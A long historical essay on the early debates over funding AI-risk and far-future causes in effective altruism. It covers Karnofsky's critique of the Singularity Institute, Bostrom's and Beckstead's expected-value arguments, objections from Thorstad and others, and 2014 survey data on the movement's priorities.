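Karnofsky's objections did more damage in combination. He thought that the institute's work would most likely make no difference. If it did make one, he expected it to raise the risk of extinction, because it encouraged people to build powerful agents on the strength of an untested theory when they could have built tools. Salamon's formula could not represent this possibility. A formula that can has to subtract the harm:

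*expected value = (chance of helping × risk removed − chance of harming × risk added) × value at stake*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gift has a 1 percent chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million, a 2 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, and a 97 percent chance of doing nothing. With seven billion lives at stake, the result is:

*(0.01 × 0.000001 − 0.02 × 0.000001) × 7,000,000,000 = −70*

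The gift's expected effect is a loss of 70 lives, or 10¹⁵ lives if the value at stake is Bostrom's figure of 10²³ people. Larger stakes strengthen the case for a long shot only if the gift is more likely to do good than harm, or would do more good than harm when it has an effect. Here they increase the expected loss. Karnofsky's Bayesian adjustment from the year before could shrink a promising estimate almost to nothing, but with his prior it could never have made that estimate negative.

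This reasoning is weak because it can just as easily give the opposite result. If the chance of helping is 2 percent and the chance of harming is 1 percent, the gift saves an expected 70 lives, or 10¹⁵ with the larger stakes. Karnofsky put no number on either chance. His two figures of over 90 percent were about how a supposedly Friendly AI would turn out and whether the theory would be relevant, not about whether a donation would do harm.

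His expectation of harm also assumed that the institute could influence what kind of AI people built. One commenter imagined a 2080 in which any student with $200 might be able to buy enough computing power to make an agent. Somebody would then build one whatever the institute recommended, and research on making agents safe would be more likely to help.

### The evidence about the institute

Karnofsky had little information about the research, so he gave a lot of weight to the people doing it. He warned that donors estimating what a project might achieve tend to picture organizations they have heard of, which are mostly the ones that succeeded. He would therefore have been extremely wary of a group that seemed poorly suited to its task, even if he had fully accepted its mission and known of no other group working on it.

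As in 2011, Karnofsky was struck by how few impressive people endorsed the institute's specific views. He doubted that Kurzweil agreed with those views any more than Thiel did, since Kurzweil seemed to think that safety depended more on transparency and strong institutions than on a theory of Friendly AI. In 2016, Karnofsky explained that he had taken the shortage of endorsements as a sign that experts knew of strong arguments against the institute and were not bothering to make them. The distinction between tools and agents was his best guess at what those arguments were, so his confidence in it came partly from the lack of endorsements.

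The institute also had few ways to find out whether its work was any good. In 2011 Karnofsky had suggested that a group with rare insight into AI should be able to sell something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software. The staff told GiveWell that releasing knowledge useful for building AGI might work against their mission. That worry was reasonable, but it left outsiders little to judge except essays, and most of the institute's publications were in philosophy.

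Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of essays on rationality, and enjoyed them. He did not think they proved that Yudkowsky was unusually rational, any more than good essays on basketball prove that someone can play. He worried that people who thought they reasoned better than others would blame their critics' reasoning when an argument failed to persuade. The institute's staff also seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts and rationality training, which had little obvious connection to building AI or developing a theory of how to make it Friendly.

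Karnofsky also raised the 2009 theft, comparing the $118,803 loss with that year's budget of $541,080 (about 22 percent). He considered it a major failure of hiring or of financial controls, and had seen no satisfactory public explanation.

Muehlhauser conceded much of this. He said the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements and its leaders had often been "pretty irrational" about running an organization. He defended the time spent on essays and conferences by arguing that a research team would need a few million dollars a year and mathematicians who cared about the problem, and that the institute had to find both first. He also explained that two former employees had taken the money. The institute had won judgments ordering them to repay all of it, and had so far recovered several thousand dollars.

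The institute had begun to change before Karnofsky's post. When Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011, he felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate. Since September 2011 the institute had acquired a working donor database, a strategic plan, monthly progress reports and proper expense tracking, and three or four people now checked its bank accounts regularly. Muehlhauser expected it to publish more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all previous years combined. But he said it was only reaching a basic level of competence, and that many of the improvements came directly from *Nonprofits for Dummies*.

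### Withholding the money

Karnofsky thought donors who cared about the institute's mission would probably serve the mission better by not giving. He did not want the institute to lose all its funding, but he thought losing support would either push it to improve or free the money for a better group.

The institute's leaders disagreed about whether money had helped it reform. Yudkowsky commented that the recent improvements could not have happened on the smaller budgets of earlier years. Muehlhauser answered that most of them cost very little, and that the institute had lacked "general rationality" more than money. Yudkowsky replied that he had known he could not run the organization himself. He said that only steady funding had let it survive long enough to hire Muehlhauser and keep him on before anyone knew he would become director. They could both be right, since donors may have paid for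 years of poor management and also for the chance to replace it.

Karnofsky suggested that people determined to give to this cause use a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor can recommend grants to charities later. If enough people put "existential risk" in the name of their fund, anyone thinking of starting a new organization could see that funding was available. Muehlhauser objected that the company running the account might ignore the donor's wishes. Karnofsky said Vanguard, Schwab and Fidelity were unlikely to do so, and Muehlhauser agreed after looking into it.

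Muehlhauser still thought that reforming the institute would be easier than starting again, because it already had donors, staff and experience. Wei Dai asked Karnofsky to describe an organization that would meet his standard, and to estimate the chance of one appearing within five or ten years if donors saved their money. A donor deciding whether to wait needs that estimate. Ignoring any loss from the delay, a 20 percent chance of finding a group ten times as effective makes waiting worth twice as much as giving now, while a 5 percent chance makes it worth half as much. But if Karnofsky was right that a gift to the institute did harm on balance, keeping the money forever would be better than giving it.

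Holden Karnofsky still called work to reduce global catastrophic risks, particularly those that might cause human extinction, a relatively promising cause, and said it was on GiveWell Labs' agenda. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies from the institute, and said that better achievements or endorsements might also change his mind. In 2016, when he described for Open Philanthropy how much his views on AI risk had changed, he gave the institute some credit for running itself better.

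## The 2013 case for giving priority to the far future

Karnofsky mostly criticized the Singularity Institute's plan and staff, and did not really dispute how much was at stake. In 2013 two philosophers argued at length that the stakes justified giving priority to the far future. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* appeared in a policy journal in February. Nick Beckstead, who had debated long shots with Karnofsky on GiveWell's blog in 2010, finished his dissertation at Rutgers University in May. Neither text argued for AI safety in particular, so a donor who accepted both still had to decide what to fund.

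### Bostrom's sum

Bostrom started from a much smaller future than the one in "Astronomical Waste". He supposed that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and that a billion people can live on it at a time. If each of them lives for 100 years, the total is:

*1,000,000,000 people × 1,000,000,000 years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives*

He then considered cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 0.01, so a millionth of it is 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million:

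*10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives*

That is 100 million lives, which matches his statement that such a cut is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. The calculation does not depend on space travel or simulated people.

A second sum in the paper does include simulated people. It puts the possible future at 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, gives that figure only a 1 percent chance of being right, and cuts the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. Bostrom valued this cut at a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10²⁰. But his own inputs give a larger result:

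*10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives*

The paper's figure is too low by a factor of ten billion. Even an error this large does not change the conclusion, which is part of the problem with using numbers of this size.

Neither calculation includes the cost of reducing the risk. If the first reduction cost $1 million, it would save lives for a cent each. At $1 trillion, each life would cost $10,000, about ten times GiveWell's 2009 estimate for VillageReach.

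Bostrom drew a rule of thumb from these sums, which he called "maxipok": maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Besides extinction, such a catastrophe could be humanity stagnating forever, reaching its full technological powers in a badly flawed way, or reaching them well and then ruining its prospects. He thought the largest risks came from future technologies, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence. He suggested that the most cost-effective step might be to fund analysis of many different existential risks and of ways to reduce them. This was sensible advice when so little was known about these risks, though his own institute did this kind of work.

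He also argued that uncertainty tends to raise estimates of very small risks. In an invented example, a scientific analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. Karnofsky had treated uncertainty as a reason to expect less from a gift. Both can be right, because doubts about the science can raise the estimated danger while doubts about a charity lower the estimated chance that it will remove the danger.

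### Beckstead's argument

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, defended a broader thesis than Bostrom's. He argued that what matters most, in expectation, is to do what is best for the general course of our descendants' development over millions, billions and trillions of years. His argument has five steps:

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
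2. If it may, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some things that people could do now would be expected to change the course of that future by more than a ridiculously small amount.
4. If the second and third steps are right, what matters most in expectation is doing what is best for that course.
5. So that is what matters most.

An action that made the future one millionth better would be enough for the third step. Beckstead described which results are best for the world and left open how much anyone has to sacrifice for them. He called his arguments highly speculative and said he was not very confident in the thesis, but he thought most thoughtful people gave it too little credence.

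To estimate the value of the future, he divided history into long periods, such as centuries, and added up how well each one goes. This takes four assumptions:

- A century in which people have good lives is better than an empty one.
- How much a century adds does not depend on what happens in other centuries.
- It makes no difference when the century comes.
- An uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

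He gave humanity at least a 1 percent chance of lasting another billion years. If it lasts that long, he gave it at least a 1 percent chance of spreading to other stars and surviving until the last of them burn out, about 100 trillion years from now:

*0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion years = 10 billion years*

Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million therefore adds 10,000 years in expectation, or 100 centuries. For comparison, he imagined ordinary good works succeeding so dramatically that the present century goes twice as well, which adds the value of one century. Cutting the risk is 100 times better, ignoring the indirect effects of the good works.

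Both 1 percent figures rest on the idea that a lower number would claim too much knowledge of the future. The second figure matters a great deal because, if humanity can never leave the solar system, a 1 percent chance of another billion years is worth only 10 million expected years. The same cut in risk then adds ten years, a tenth of what the victory for good works adds. Bostrom's calculation works without space travel only because it assumes that humanity will last the full billion years if it avoids the catastrophe.

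### Trajectory changes and ripple effects

Bostrom concluded that people who want to help humanity as a whole should usually concentrate on existential risk. Beckstead thought this did not follow from the size of the future. He used "trajectory" to mean a rough summary of how the future unfolds, including how rich and happy people are and what technology they have. Curing a child's blindness directly benefits the child, who may also grow up to be more productive and bring the country's development forward very slightly. A trajectory change, by contrast, alters where the world is heading and not just how soon it gets there.

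Preventing extinction would be an extreme trajectory change, but there may be many smaller ones. The US Constitution is a better example of one than the light bulb, which somebody else would have invented later if Thomas Edison had not. Different authors could easily have written a different constitution, and the US Constitution is now hard to amend. A lasting improvement in moral values that made the whole future one millionth better would be worth as much as removing a one-in-a-million risk of losing all of it, and it might be easier to achieve.

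Bostrom replied to Beckstead in an email that his definition already covered many of these changes, since permanent confinement to a much worse future counts as an existential catastrophe. He thought the concept was most useful if the likely futures were either very good or very bad. He also mentioned the idea that many civilizations that became good enough would eventually approach the best possible course.

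Ordinary good works may also affect the far future through what Beckstead called ripple effects. To show how, he made a rough calculation about nuclear war. He supposed a 1 percent chance of war between major nuclear powers over the next 100 years, a 1 percent chance that it becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1 percent chance that such a war leads to extinction. If faster development gets humanity through the same period in 99 years, the risk of war drops by a hundredth:

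*0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 10 billion years = 100 years*

Speeding up development by one year would then add 100 years in expectation. Thiel, who feared stagnation, might have liked this result. Beckstead accepted that another calculation could just as well show a loss of 100 years. Someone worried about AI could easily produce one, because faster progress may leave less time to make AI safe. Beckstead claimed only that the effects in each direction were unlikely to cancel out.

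He wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed substantially more important to him than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries innovate and produce more, which creates larger ripple effects. But other things are rarely equal for a donor, since saving a life costs more in a rich country. On Shulman's figures for vaccination, the ripple effects there would have to be hundreds of times larger to make up for the higher cost.

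The thesis therefore leaves a choice between targeted and broad ways of shaping the future. Tracking asteroids is targeted because it deals with one danger, while better education for talented young people is broad because it should help humanity with problems that nobody has foreseen. Teaching children to look after the future lies somewhere in between. Two months after finishing the thesis, Beckstead presented preliminary thoughts on this choice in *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013), at a weekend event run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. He saw weaknesses in both approaches, since targeted plans often depend on many speculative steps and broad ones assume that ordinary improvements have good effects over a very long time.

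### From the far future to AI

The dissertation's list of possible catastrophes includes climate change, future bioterrorism, nuclear war and dangerous new technologies. To get from its thesis to a gift for AI safety, a donor needs several more premises:

- People will probably build AI far more capable than humans, and soon enough for present work to matter.
- Its arrival will end humanity's future or settle its course for a very long time.
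- The result could well be bad unless someone works to prevent that.
- More money now would improve the odds, and nobody else would do the same work anyway.
- The money would do more good there than in other targeted projects or in broad ones.

Muehlhauser accepted all of these. In a 2013 exchange with Beckstead, he wrote that superintelligence was largely inevitable, so almost all of our effect on the far future must come from our effect on how superintelligence develops. Someone had once told him that giving to a malaria charity would, through ripple effects, improve that development more than direct work on AI risk would. He found this implausible, but admitted that people understood very little about ripple effects or about how research like MIRI's would affect the world.

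Yudkowsky added that his case for Friendly AI did not depend only on the size of the future. He saw the future as pass-fail, depending on whether anyone builds a safe self-improving AI before something makes that permanently impossible. Beckstead agreed that the size of the future did not settle much about Friendly AI. He thought more depended on how well humanity would respond to the risk without help, how tractable the problem was, how much effort was already going into it, and what else the money could do. These questions closely resemble Open Philanthropy's criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability.

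In the MIRI interview *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, Muehlhauser asked how anyone could make progress on such questions. Beckstead first suggested the kind of work GiveWell Labs was doing, which compared causes by importance and tractability. He also saw a role for research by MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and for historical studies of how civilization had coped with unprecedented challenges. Beckstead had worked at GiveWell as a summer research analyst, and he later became a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy.

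In 2021 the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill put numbers on some of the missing premises. They were defending strong longtermism, roughly the thesis that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future. They assumed at least a 0.1 percent chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1 percent of such catastrophes:

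*0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001*

A billion dollars would therefore cut the risk by one in 100,000, and each $100 by one in a trillion. Each $100 would then be worth an expected trillion lives on their main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, and 100 lives on their most restricted estimate of 10¹⁴.

With these inputs, the case for giving depends on counting future people. If a donor counts only the eight billion people now alive, $100 saves 0.008 lives, or one life for $12,500, and a good health charity is the better choice. Salamon estimated a far lower cost per present life only because her inputs were much higher. The 1 percent figure for what $1 billion can achieve is also a judgment, like her 30 percent for current work.

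### People who may never exist

A common reply to the far-future argument is the person-affecting view, which Bostrom had discussed in 2003. Beckstead wrote a chapter on its different forms. A strict version gives no weight to "extra" people, such as those who will exist only if we make a certain choice, while a moderate version gives them less weight than other people.

His strongest cases against the strict version involve extinction. Suppose everyone alive agrees to have no children, nobody minds, and everybody ends up slightly better off. On the strict view, nothing bad has happened when the last person dies. Many people who hold such views also think it is bad to create a child who will only suffer. If they count future misery but not future happiness, they have to prefer an empty world to one in which nearly everyone flourishes and a few people have terrible lives.

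Beckstead conceded that his own view also faced a hard case, in which a philanthropist can either restore the sight of ten blind people or pay couples to have ten children they would not otherwise have had. The children would have sight and everything else that a good life offers, so an approach that counts everyone equally seems to favor them. He agreed that this was implausible but found it easier to accept than the opposing side's conclusions about extinction. A reader with different intuitions could find it harder to accept.

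Moderate views avoid the worst results about extinction but have trouble with small weights. Beckstead imagined a mother choosing between a child with a neutral life, worth 0, and a child with a 95 percent chance of a rich life, worth 100, and a 5 percent chance of a bad one, worth −100. If happiness gets only 5 percent of its normal weight because the child is "extra", and suffering gets its full weight, the second option comes out worse:

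*0.95 × 100 × 0.05 + 0.05 × (−100) = −0.25*

He added that the far future would still be very important even at a weight of 1 percent. By his own cautious figures, that weight lowers the value of reducing extinction risk by one in a million from 100 centuries to one, which only equals the value of making the present century twice as good. Reducing the risk would still be the better aim if it is much easier, as it probably is.

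Other people accept that future lives count but think that each additional good century matters less once there have been many. Beckstead answered them with a story in which world leaders decide to pay for a defense against asteroids. Scientists then discover that a huge number of people lived wonderful lives long ago in an unreachable part of the universe. The leaders decide that the defense is now much less important because so much value already exists. Beckstead found it unreasonable for ancient history to affect this decision.

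In a later article for the Global Priorities Project, he argued that the value of a trajectory change does not have to depend on how many people there will be. Someone who doubts that a larger population is better might still care whether the people who do exist live well.

### Whether anything lasts

Another objection is that the effects of what we do now will fade over time. One reader told Beckstead that any change to the English language, American politics or the New York subway would be irrelevant in 5,000 years, just as changes in ancient Egypt are irrelevant to us. Extinction was the exception, because nobody can undo it.

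Beckstead acknowledged that future people would repair most flaws if they had good values, but some flaws might prevent their own repair. A constitution might favor one group and require such a large majority to amend it that it is never reformed. An early market might give most of the available resources to people who do not want to spend them on anything good. He offered these possibilities tentatively and had no estimate of how likely they were.

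This objection strengthens the case for work on extinction. If the effects of everything else fade, a donor who cares about the far future has fewer alternatives to compare it with. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a more recent criticism of maxipok, therefore disputes the premise. It argues that values, institutions and the distribution of resources might become fixed this century in ways that shape civilization indefinitely. It also rejects the idea that futures divide neatly into very good and very bad ones, partly because different groups may end up controlling different shares of the future's resources. If the paper is right, a donor who cares about the far future would have more to do than help avoid catastrophe.

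Such changes have since become their own subject of study. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, which thanks Beckstead for early discussions, considers how lasting changes to humanity's future might guide what we do now. A grant from Open Philanthropy paid for the work.

Even if some effects last, it is unclear how many decisions should depend on them. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism. The expansive form is the claim that there are many ways to improve the far future, and that these determine the value of our options in nearly every choice, even after people have invested heavily in the best-known ones. Greaves and Tarsney do not decide between the two forms. The minimal form could justify a donor's early grant for AI safety without doing much to show whether the thousandth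 is justified.

### If the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad raised a problem that does not depend on any unusual ethical view. People who want to reduce existential risk often say that the risk is high. If it stays high, humanity will probably not last long even if it survives this century, so there is less of a future to save.

In a simple version of his model, every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, and the risk of extinction is the same in each. If the risk is 20 percent per century, the expected number of good centuries is:

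*0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4*

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by one percentage point, to 19 percent. If they survive the century, they will have had one good century and can expect four more, so the expected total becomes 0.81 × 5, or 4.05 centuries. Cutting extinction risk by a full percentage point, a million times the first reduction Bostrom considered, therefore adds five years. The table shows how this gain changes with the level of risk.

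| Risk this century | Risk in each later century | Expected good centuries | Gain from cutting this century's risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4 | 0.05 centuries |
| 2% | 2% | 49 | 0.5 centuries |
| 20% | 0.01% | 8,000 | 100 centuries |

Removing all of this century's risk adds exactly one century in each of the first two rows and 2,000 in the third. The third row represents what Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. He argued that the evidence for this hypothesis is poor.

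The objection also applies to Bostrom's sum. A billion years is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the average risk would have to be below about one in 500,000 per century. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad used Bostrom's passage to open a series on how people have inflated the value of reducing these risks.

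Beckstead recognized that humanity can have a long future only if the risk of extinction falls. He thought this might happen through better surveillance technology or political institutions, or because people would spread to many stars, where no single disaster could destroy them all. Advocates of AI safety often add that a well-designed superintelligence could end most other dangers. If so, AI is both a major source of the risk and one of the main reasons to expect it to fall.

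The expected-value argument doesn't require confidence about any of this. If the third row has a 1 percent chance of being right and the first row 99 percent, the percentage-point reduction in risk is worth about 1.05 centuries, roughly 20 times what it is worth if the risk certainly stays high. But nearly all of that value comes from the 1 percent chance, which is again a guess about the distant future. On Thorstad's argument, reducing risk still has a good deal of value, especially for people now alive, but its astronomical value depends on a claim that needs its own evidence.

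### Tiny probabilities

Beckstead did not think he could dismiss the objection that his reasoning favors tiny chances of enormous payoffs, and he gave two chapters to it. In the first, God gives a dying man a ticket that will almost certainly provide one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years, with a very slightly lower chance of working, then for one worth 100 years, and so on. Each exchange looks like a good deal, but after enough of them the man holds a ticket for an unimaginably long life that will almost certainly fail, and he dies that night.

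The dissertation's arithmetic is wrong here. Each ticket in the story has 0.9999 times the previous ticket's chance of working, and Beckstead writes that 10,000 exchanges reduce the chance to about one in 20,000. They actually reduce it to about 37 percent, and reaching one in 20,000 would take roughly 100,000 exchanges. The puzzle is the same with 100,000 exchanges.

Only three responses are possible. A timid theory rejects one of the exchanges, even though the next ticket is vastly better and hardly any riskier. A reckless theory accepts them all. The third response is to deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

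Timid theories place an upper limit on how good an outcome can be, and this has strange results. Suppose that ten trillion years of happy life is close to the limit. A timid person then has to choose the first of these two coin tosses:

- heads gives ten trillion years of happy life, and tails gives one hour of misery
- heads gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life, and tails gives two hours of misery

The second toss is a chance at a life 10⁶⁷ times as long, at the risk of one more hour of misery, but the extra years add almost no value when a life's value is already close to its limit.

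Recklessness has a different problem, and Beckstead's four assumptions imply recklessness because they set no limit on how good the future can be. He proved that a reckless person who prefers infinite goods to finite ones, and who follows a few standard rules of rational choice, must also be a fanatic. A fanatic prefers any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, to any finite good. Even if our descendants were almost certain that infinite value was impossible, fanaticism would require them to spend nearly everything on looking for it, because they could never be completely certain.

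People cannot easily avoid fanaticism by being unsure which moral theory is right. Beckstead showed that if they give some credence to a fanatical theory, their decisions will also be fanatical, provided they combine their theories in a way that satisfies expected utility theory and respects whatever the theories agree on.

He had no solution, and in the next chapter he considered using a timid theory everywhere. He found that this could make present choices almost pointless, because if the universe is infinite and already contains infinitely many happy people, total value may be at its limit whatever we do. He recommended using his four assumptions to compare finite outcomes, and supposing that whatever is best for the far future is also best for any infinite goods, since our descendants would be better placed to pursue them. If that supposition turned out to be false, he thought people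 should switch to a timid theory.

Beckstead defended this open inconsistency by pointing out that physicists used Niels Bohr's model of the atom for more than a decade although they knew it contradicted itself. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because physicists could use experiments to find out where Bohr's model worked, but donors have no similar way to find out where to stop trusting expected values.

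Beckstead later developed the paradox in a paper with the philosopher Teruji Thomas. In their version, each exchange multiplies the chance of success by 0.999, and after 50,000 exchanges that chance is less than one in 10²¹. They proved more generally that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be timid, reckless or non-transitive. This makes fanaticism a weaker objection to longtermism in particular, because anyone who rejects reckless theories has to accept one that is timid or non-transitive.

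The probabilities in real appeals for money were much higher than the odds on the devil's last ticket. Bostrom's first example of a reduction in risk amounts to a one in 100 million chance of preventing catastrophe, about a tenth of the chance that made voting seem reasonable in Beckstead's 2010 comparison. But a $100 donation that cuts the risk by one in a trillion is 100,000 times less likely to matter than the vote, and the paradox does not show where between those two probabilities a sensible person should stop.

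## The dispute between global poverty and existential risk in effective altruism, 2013 to 2015

Beckstead finished his dissertation just as donors from two different backgrounds were starting to call themselves effective altruists. Some had come to the movement through an interest in global poverty, often by reading the philosopher Peter Singer, joining Giving What We Can or following GiveWell's recommendations. Others had come through LessWrong and Bostrom's papers, and were more likely to want to talk about extinction and AI.

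Karnofsky met several of the LessWrong people in 2007, before the movement had a name. He later wrote for Open Philanthropy that altruism had not seemed central to them and that their blogs were mostly about rationality. They pointed him to Bostrom's argument for reducing existential risk. His friends generally found such arguments "crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly" when he tried them out. He noticed more interest in charity in 2010, when LessWrong ran an article on giving effectively and then a contest for the best article on efficient charity.

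By 2013 MIRI was describing its own work in the movement's terms. MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) credited Beckstead with clarifying the assumptions behind the far-future argument. Soon afterwards GiveWell, Giving What We Can and MIRI all sent people to an Effective Altruism Summit. Muehlhauser was pleased to see them together, and described the movement in *Four focus areas of effective altruism*, roughly in order of size and visibility:

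- **Poverty reduction**, including GiveWell, Good Ventures and Giving What We Can
- **Meta effective altruism**, meaning work that helps other altruists, such as the career advice of 80,000 Hours
- **The far future**, including MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute
- **Animal suffering**, for which he knew of only one organization, Effective Animal Activism

Muehlhauser thought effective altruists generally cared equally about people wherever they lived, but did not all think explicit cost-effectiveness calculations were the best way to choose a cause. Many worked in several areas because they were unsure about both facts and values.

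People who agreed about the far future could still disagree about where to give. Muehlhauser noted that Karnofsky and the researcher Paul Christiano had argued that reducing poverty might do more for the far future than direct attempts to protect it.

### What the surveys found

The movement's first large survey began in May 2014. Hurford, Reese and colleagues report in *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* that 2,408 people opened it and 813 said they could, however loosely, be described as effective altruists. One estimate at the time put the movement at 1,000 to 2,000 people, so the survey may have reached at least 40 percent of it.

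Respondents could support as many causes as they liked.

| Cause | Supporters | Share of the 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | 579 | 71% |
| Metacharity | 422 | 52% |
| Risks from AI | 332 | 41% |
| Other existential risks | 301 | 37% |
| Animals | 296 | 36% |
| Other far-future concerns | 233 | 29% |
| At least one of AI, other existential risks and the far future | 441 | 54% |

Of the 813 respondents, 579 supported poverty work and 441 supported at least one far-future cause. At least 207 people, just over a quarter of the sample, must therefore have supported both. The dispute about where to give was partly between two groups, but many people also had to decide between causes they supported.

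In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford and colleagues called poverty the clear leader. A commenter on the forum version thought the movement looked roughly evenly split, since poverty had less than twice as much support as animals. The commenter also pointed out that a test for statistical significance was not very informative, because nobody had expected the causes to have exactly equal support.

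The sample probably included too many LessWrong readers, because the survey appeared on LessWrong but not on the websites of GiveWell, Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours. About 31 percent of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, compared with 10 percent through Giving What We Can and 5 percent each through GiveWell and a talk by Singer.

This may have raised support for work on existential risk, though perhaps not by much. Among people who followed the LessWrong link, 45.5 percent supported it, compared with 40 percent of those who came from the movement's Facebook group. Poverty had more support in both groups, at 65.6 percent among those from LessWrong and 75.8 percent among those from Facebook.

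The survey's figures on donations are much rougher. The 588 effective altruists who reported their donations gave $5.23 million in 2013. One person gave $2 million of that, or 38 percent, while the median gift was $450 and 127 people gave nothing. A single wealthy donor could therefore easily outweigh hundreds of people who preferred another cause.

The Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, had the most donors in the survey, with 211. The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worm infections, had 114, and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, had 101. GiveWell recommended all three. MIRI was fourth with 77. These figures count donors, not dollars, but they show that MIRI already had a place in the movement's giving beside charities with far better evidence.

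*The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* (Cundy, 2016) reported total donations of $6,765,244 for the following year, about 29 percent more. The median fell to $330, but people who had been involved since 2013 or earlier gave a median of $1,500. Newer members apparently gave much less, perhaps because many of them were students. This survey also used a convenience sample and relied on people's memory of what they had given.

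### Flow-through effects

An obvious advantage of giving to global health was that somebody could check what the money did. GiveWell had recently decided that the Against Malaria Foundation had more money than it could use for the time being, and wanted to see how it spent what it had. The same judgment would have been hard to make about research meant to prevent a catastrophe decades later. Donors concerned with extinction could reply that being able to measure a small benefit well was no reason to ignore a much larger one.

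Karnofsky thought poverty relief might also improve the long-term future. In May 2013, GiveWell's *Flow-through effects* argued that economic development and general human empowerment were likely to do substantial good on balance, often in unexpected ways. Beckstead called flow-through effects "ripple effects".

Karnofsky's main evidence was that life had improved in nearly every measurable way since the Industrial Revolution. He acknowledged that GiveWell had done much less research on the question than it would have liked. In another post that month, GiveWell (2013) called global catastrophic risks the most worrying argument against this optimism. The history supports the claim that growth makes people better off, but it is weaker evidence that growth makes humanity safer, because people developed nuclear weapons in the same period.

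In August Karnofsky discussed the problem by phone with Beckstead, Christiano, Shulman and Robert Wiblin. The transcript, *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), describes the call as a test of whether people from GiveWell and Giving What We Can could improve each other's ideas about choosing causes.

### The meeting of January 2014

The argument became more specific on January 16, 2014, when Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. In MIRI's transcript, *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, the three took about nine pages to clear up a difference in how they used "existential risk." Karnofsky had taken it to mean an event that quickly kills everyone, while Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser also included any future in which humanity survives but falls far short of its potential.

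In the transcript, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) discuss a graph that Karnofsky drew of living standards and human power over the environment. The line is flat for most of history and then rises steeply. Karnofsky thought that nobody fully understood why this rise had begun, so people could not be sure they could restart it after a disaster. He therefore thought that a catastrophe that left survivors might also ruin the far future, and he saw little use in sharply distinguishing global catastrophes from existential risks.

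Yudkowsky answered that the distinction mattered a lot if one event had a 90 percent chance of permanently ending humanity's prospects and another had a 1 percent chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but doubted that anyone could estimate these probabilities well enough.

Yudkowsky then described two routes to an interstellar civilization: either the world carries on much as it has, or "something weird happens", such as AI that improves itself. He thought people worried about existential risk expected both the worst disasters and the best futures to involve something weird. If they are right, keeping economic growth going is only a small part of the problem.

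Karnofsky gave three reasons for donating to the Against Malaria Foundation anyway:

- It might make the world slightly better able to withstand a catastrophe.
- It did good even if nobody could predict what would matter in the far future.
- It had helped GiveWell become influential enough to work on other problems.

He admitted that the first benefit was small compared with the influence Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser hoped to have, but he was less sure that an ordinary donor could have anything like that influence. He said that when people know very little, doing a little good is better than taking a wild guess. He also thought that people had been very bad at visualizing the future and very good at simply doing things that help.

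Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser agreed about the record but worried that growth might make AI more dangerous. They argued that work on more powerful AI is easier to spread among many researchers and funders than safety research is, so faster growth could bring superhuman AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. They were much less confident in this argument than in their other views about AI, and it would have been a rather speculative reason not to fund global poverty charities.

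### Neglected causes and large numbers

Karnofsky also complained that when he asked people why they thought existential risk was the most important cause, many told him to read "Astronomical Waste". The essay did not discuss whether anyone was already working on these risks, and he thought its readers should have found out before deciding where to give. Yudkowsky agreed and suggested a joint statement. He looked at the essay again during the meeting and found nothing incorrect, but wished it had warned readers not to assume that charities focused on existential risk were the best choice.

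Yudkowsky also asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he tried to fund work on risks from biological weapons, nanotechnology or AI. Karnofsky answered, "Less than Good Ventures has." He called existential risks a great opportunity and said there was "not nearly enough funding there", but he wanted to look at other causes before deciding how neglected existential risks were.

This was 19 months before Open Philanthropy's first AI grant. Karnofsky was already leaning towards funding the area because other funders seemed to have neglected it, but he had not accepted that it had the highest expected value. He said that choosing the single option with the highest expected value would be a bad way to do his job, which was to advise a philanthropist on a wide range of causes.

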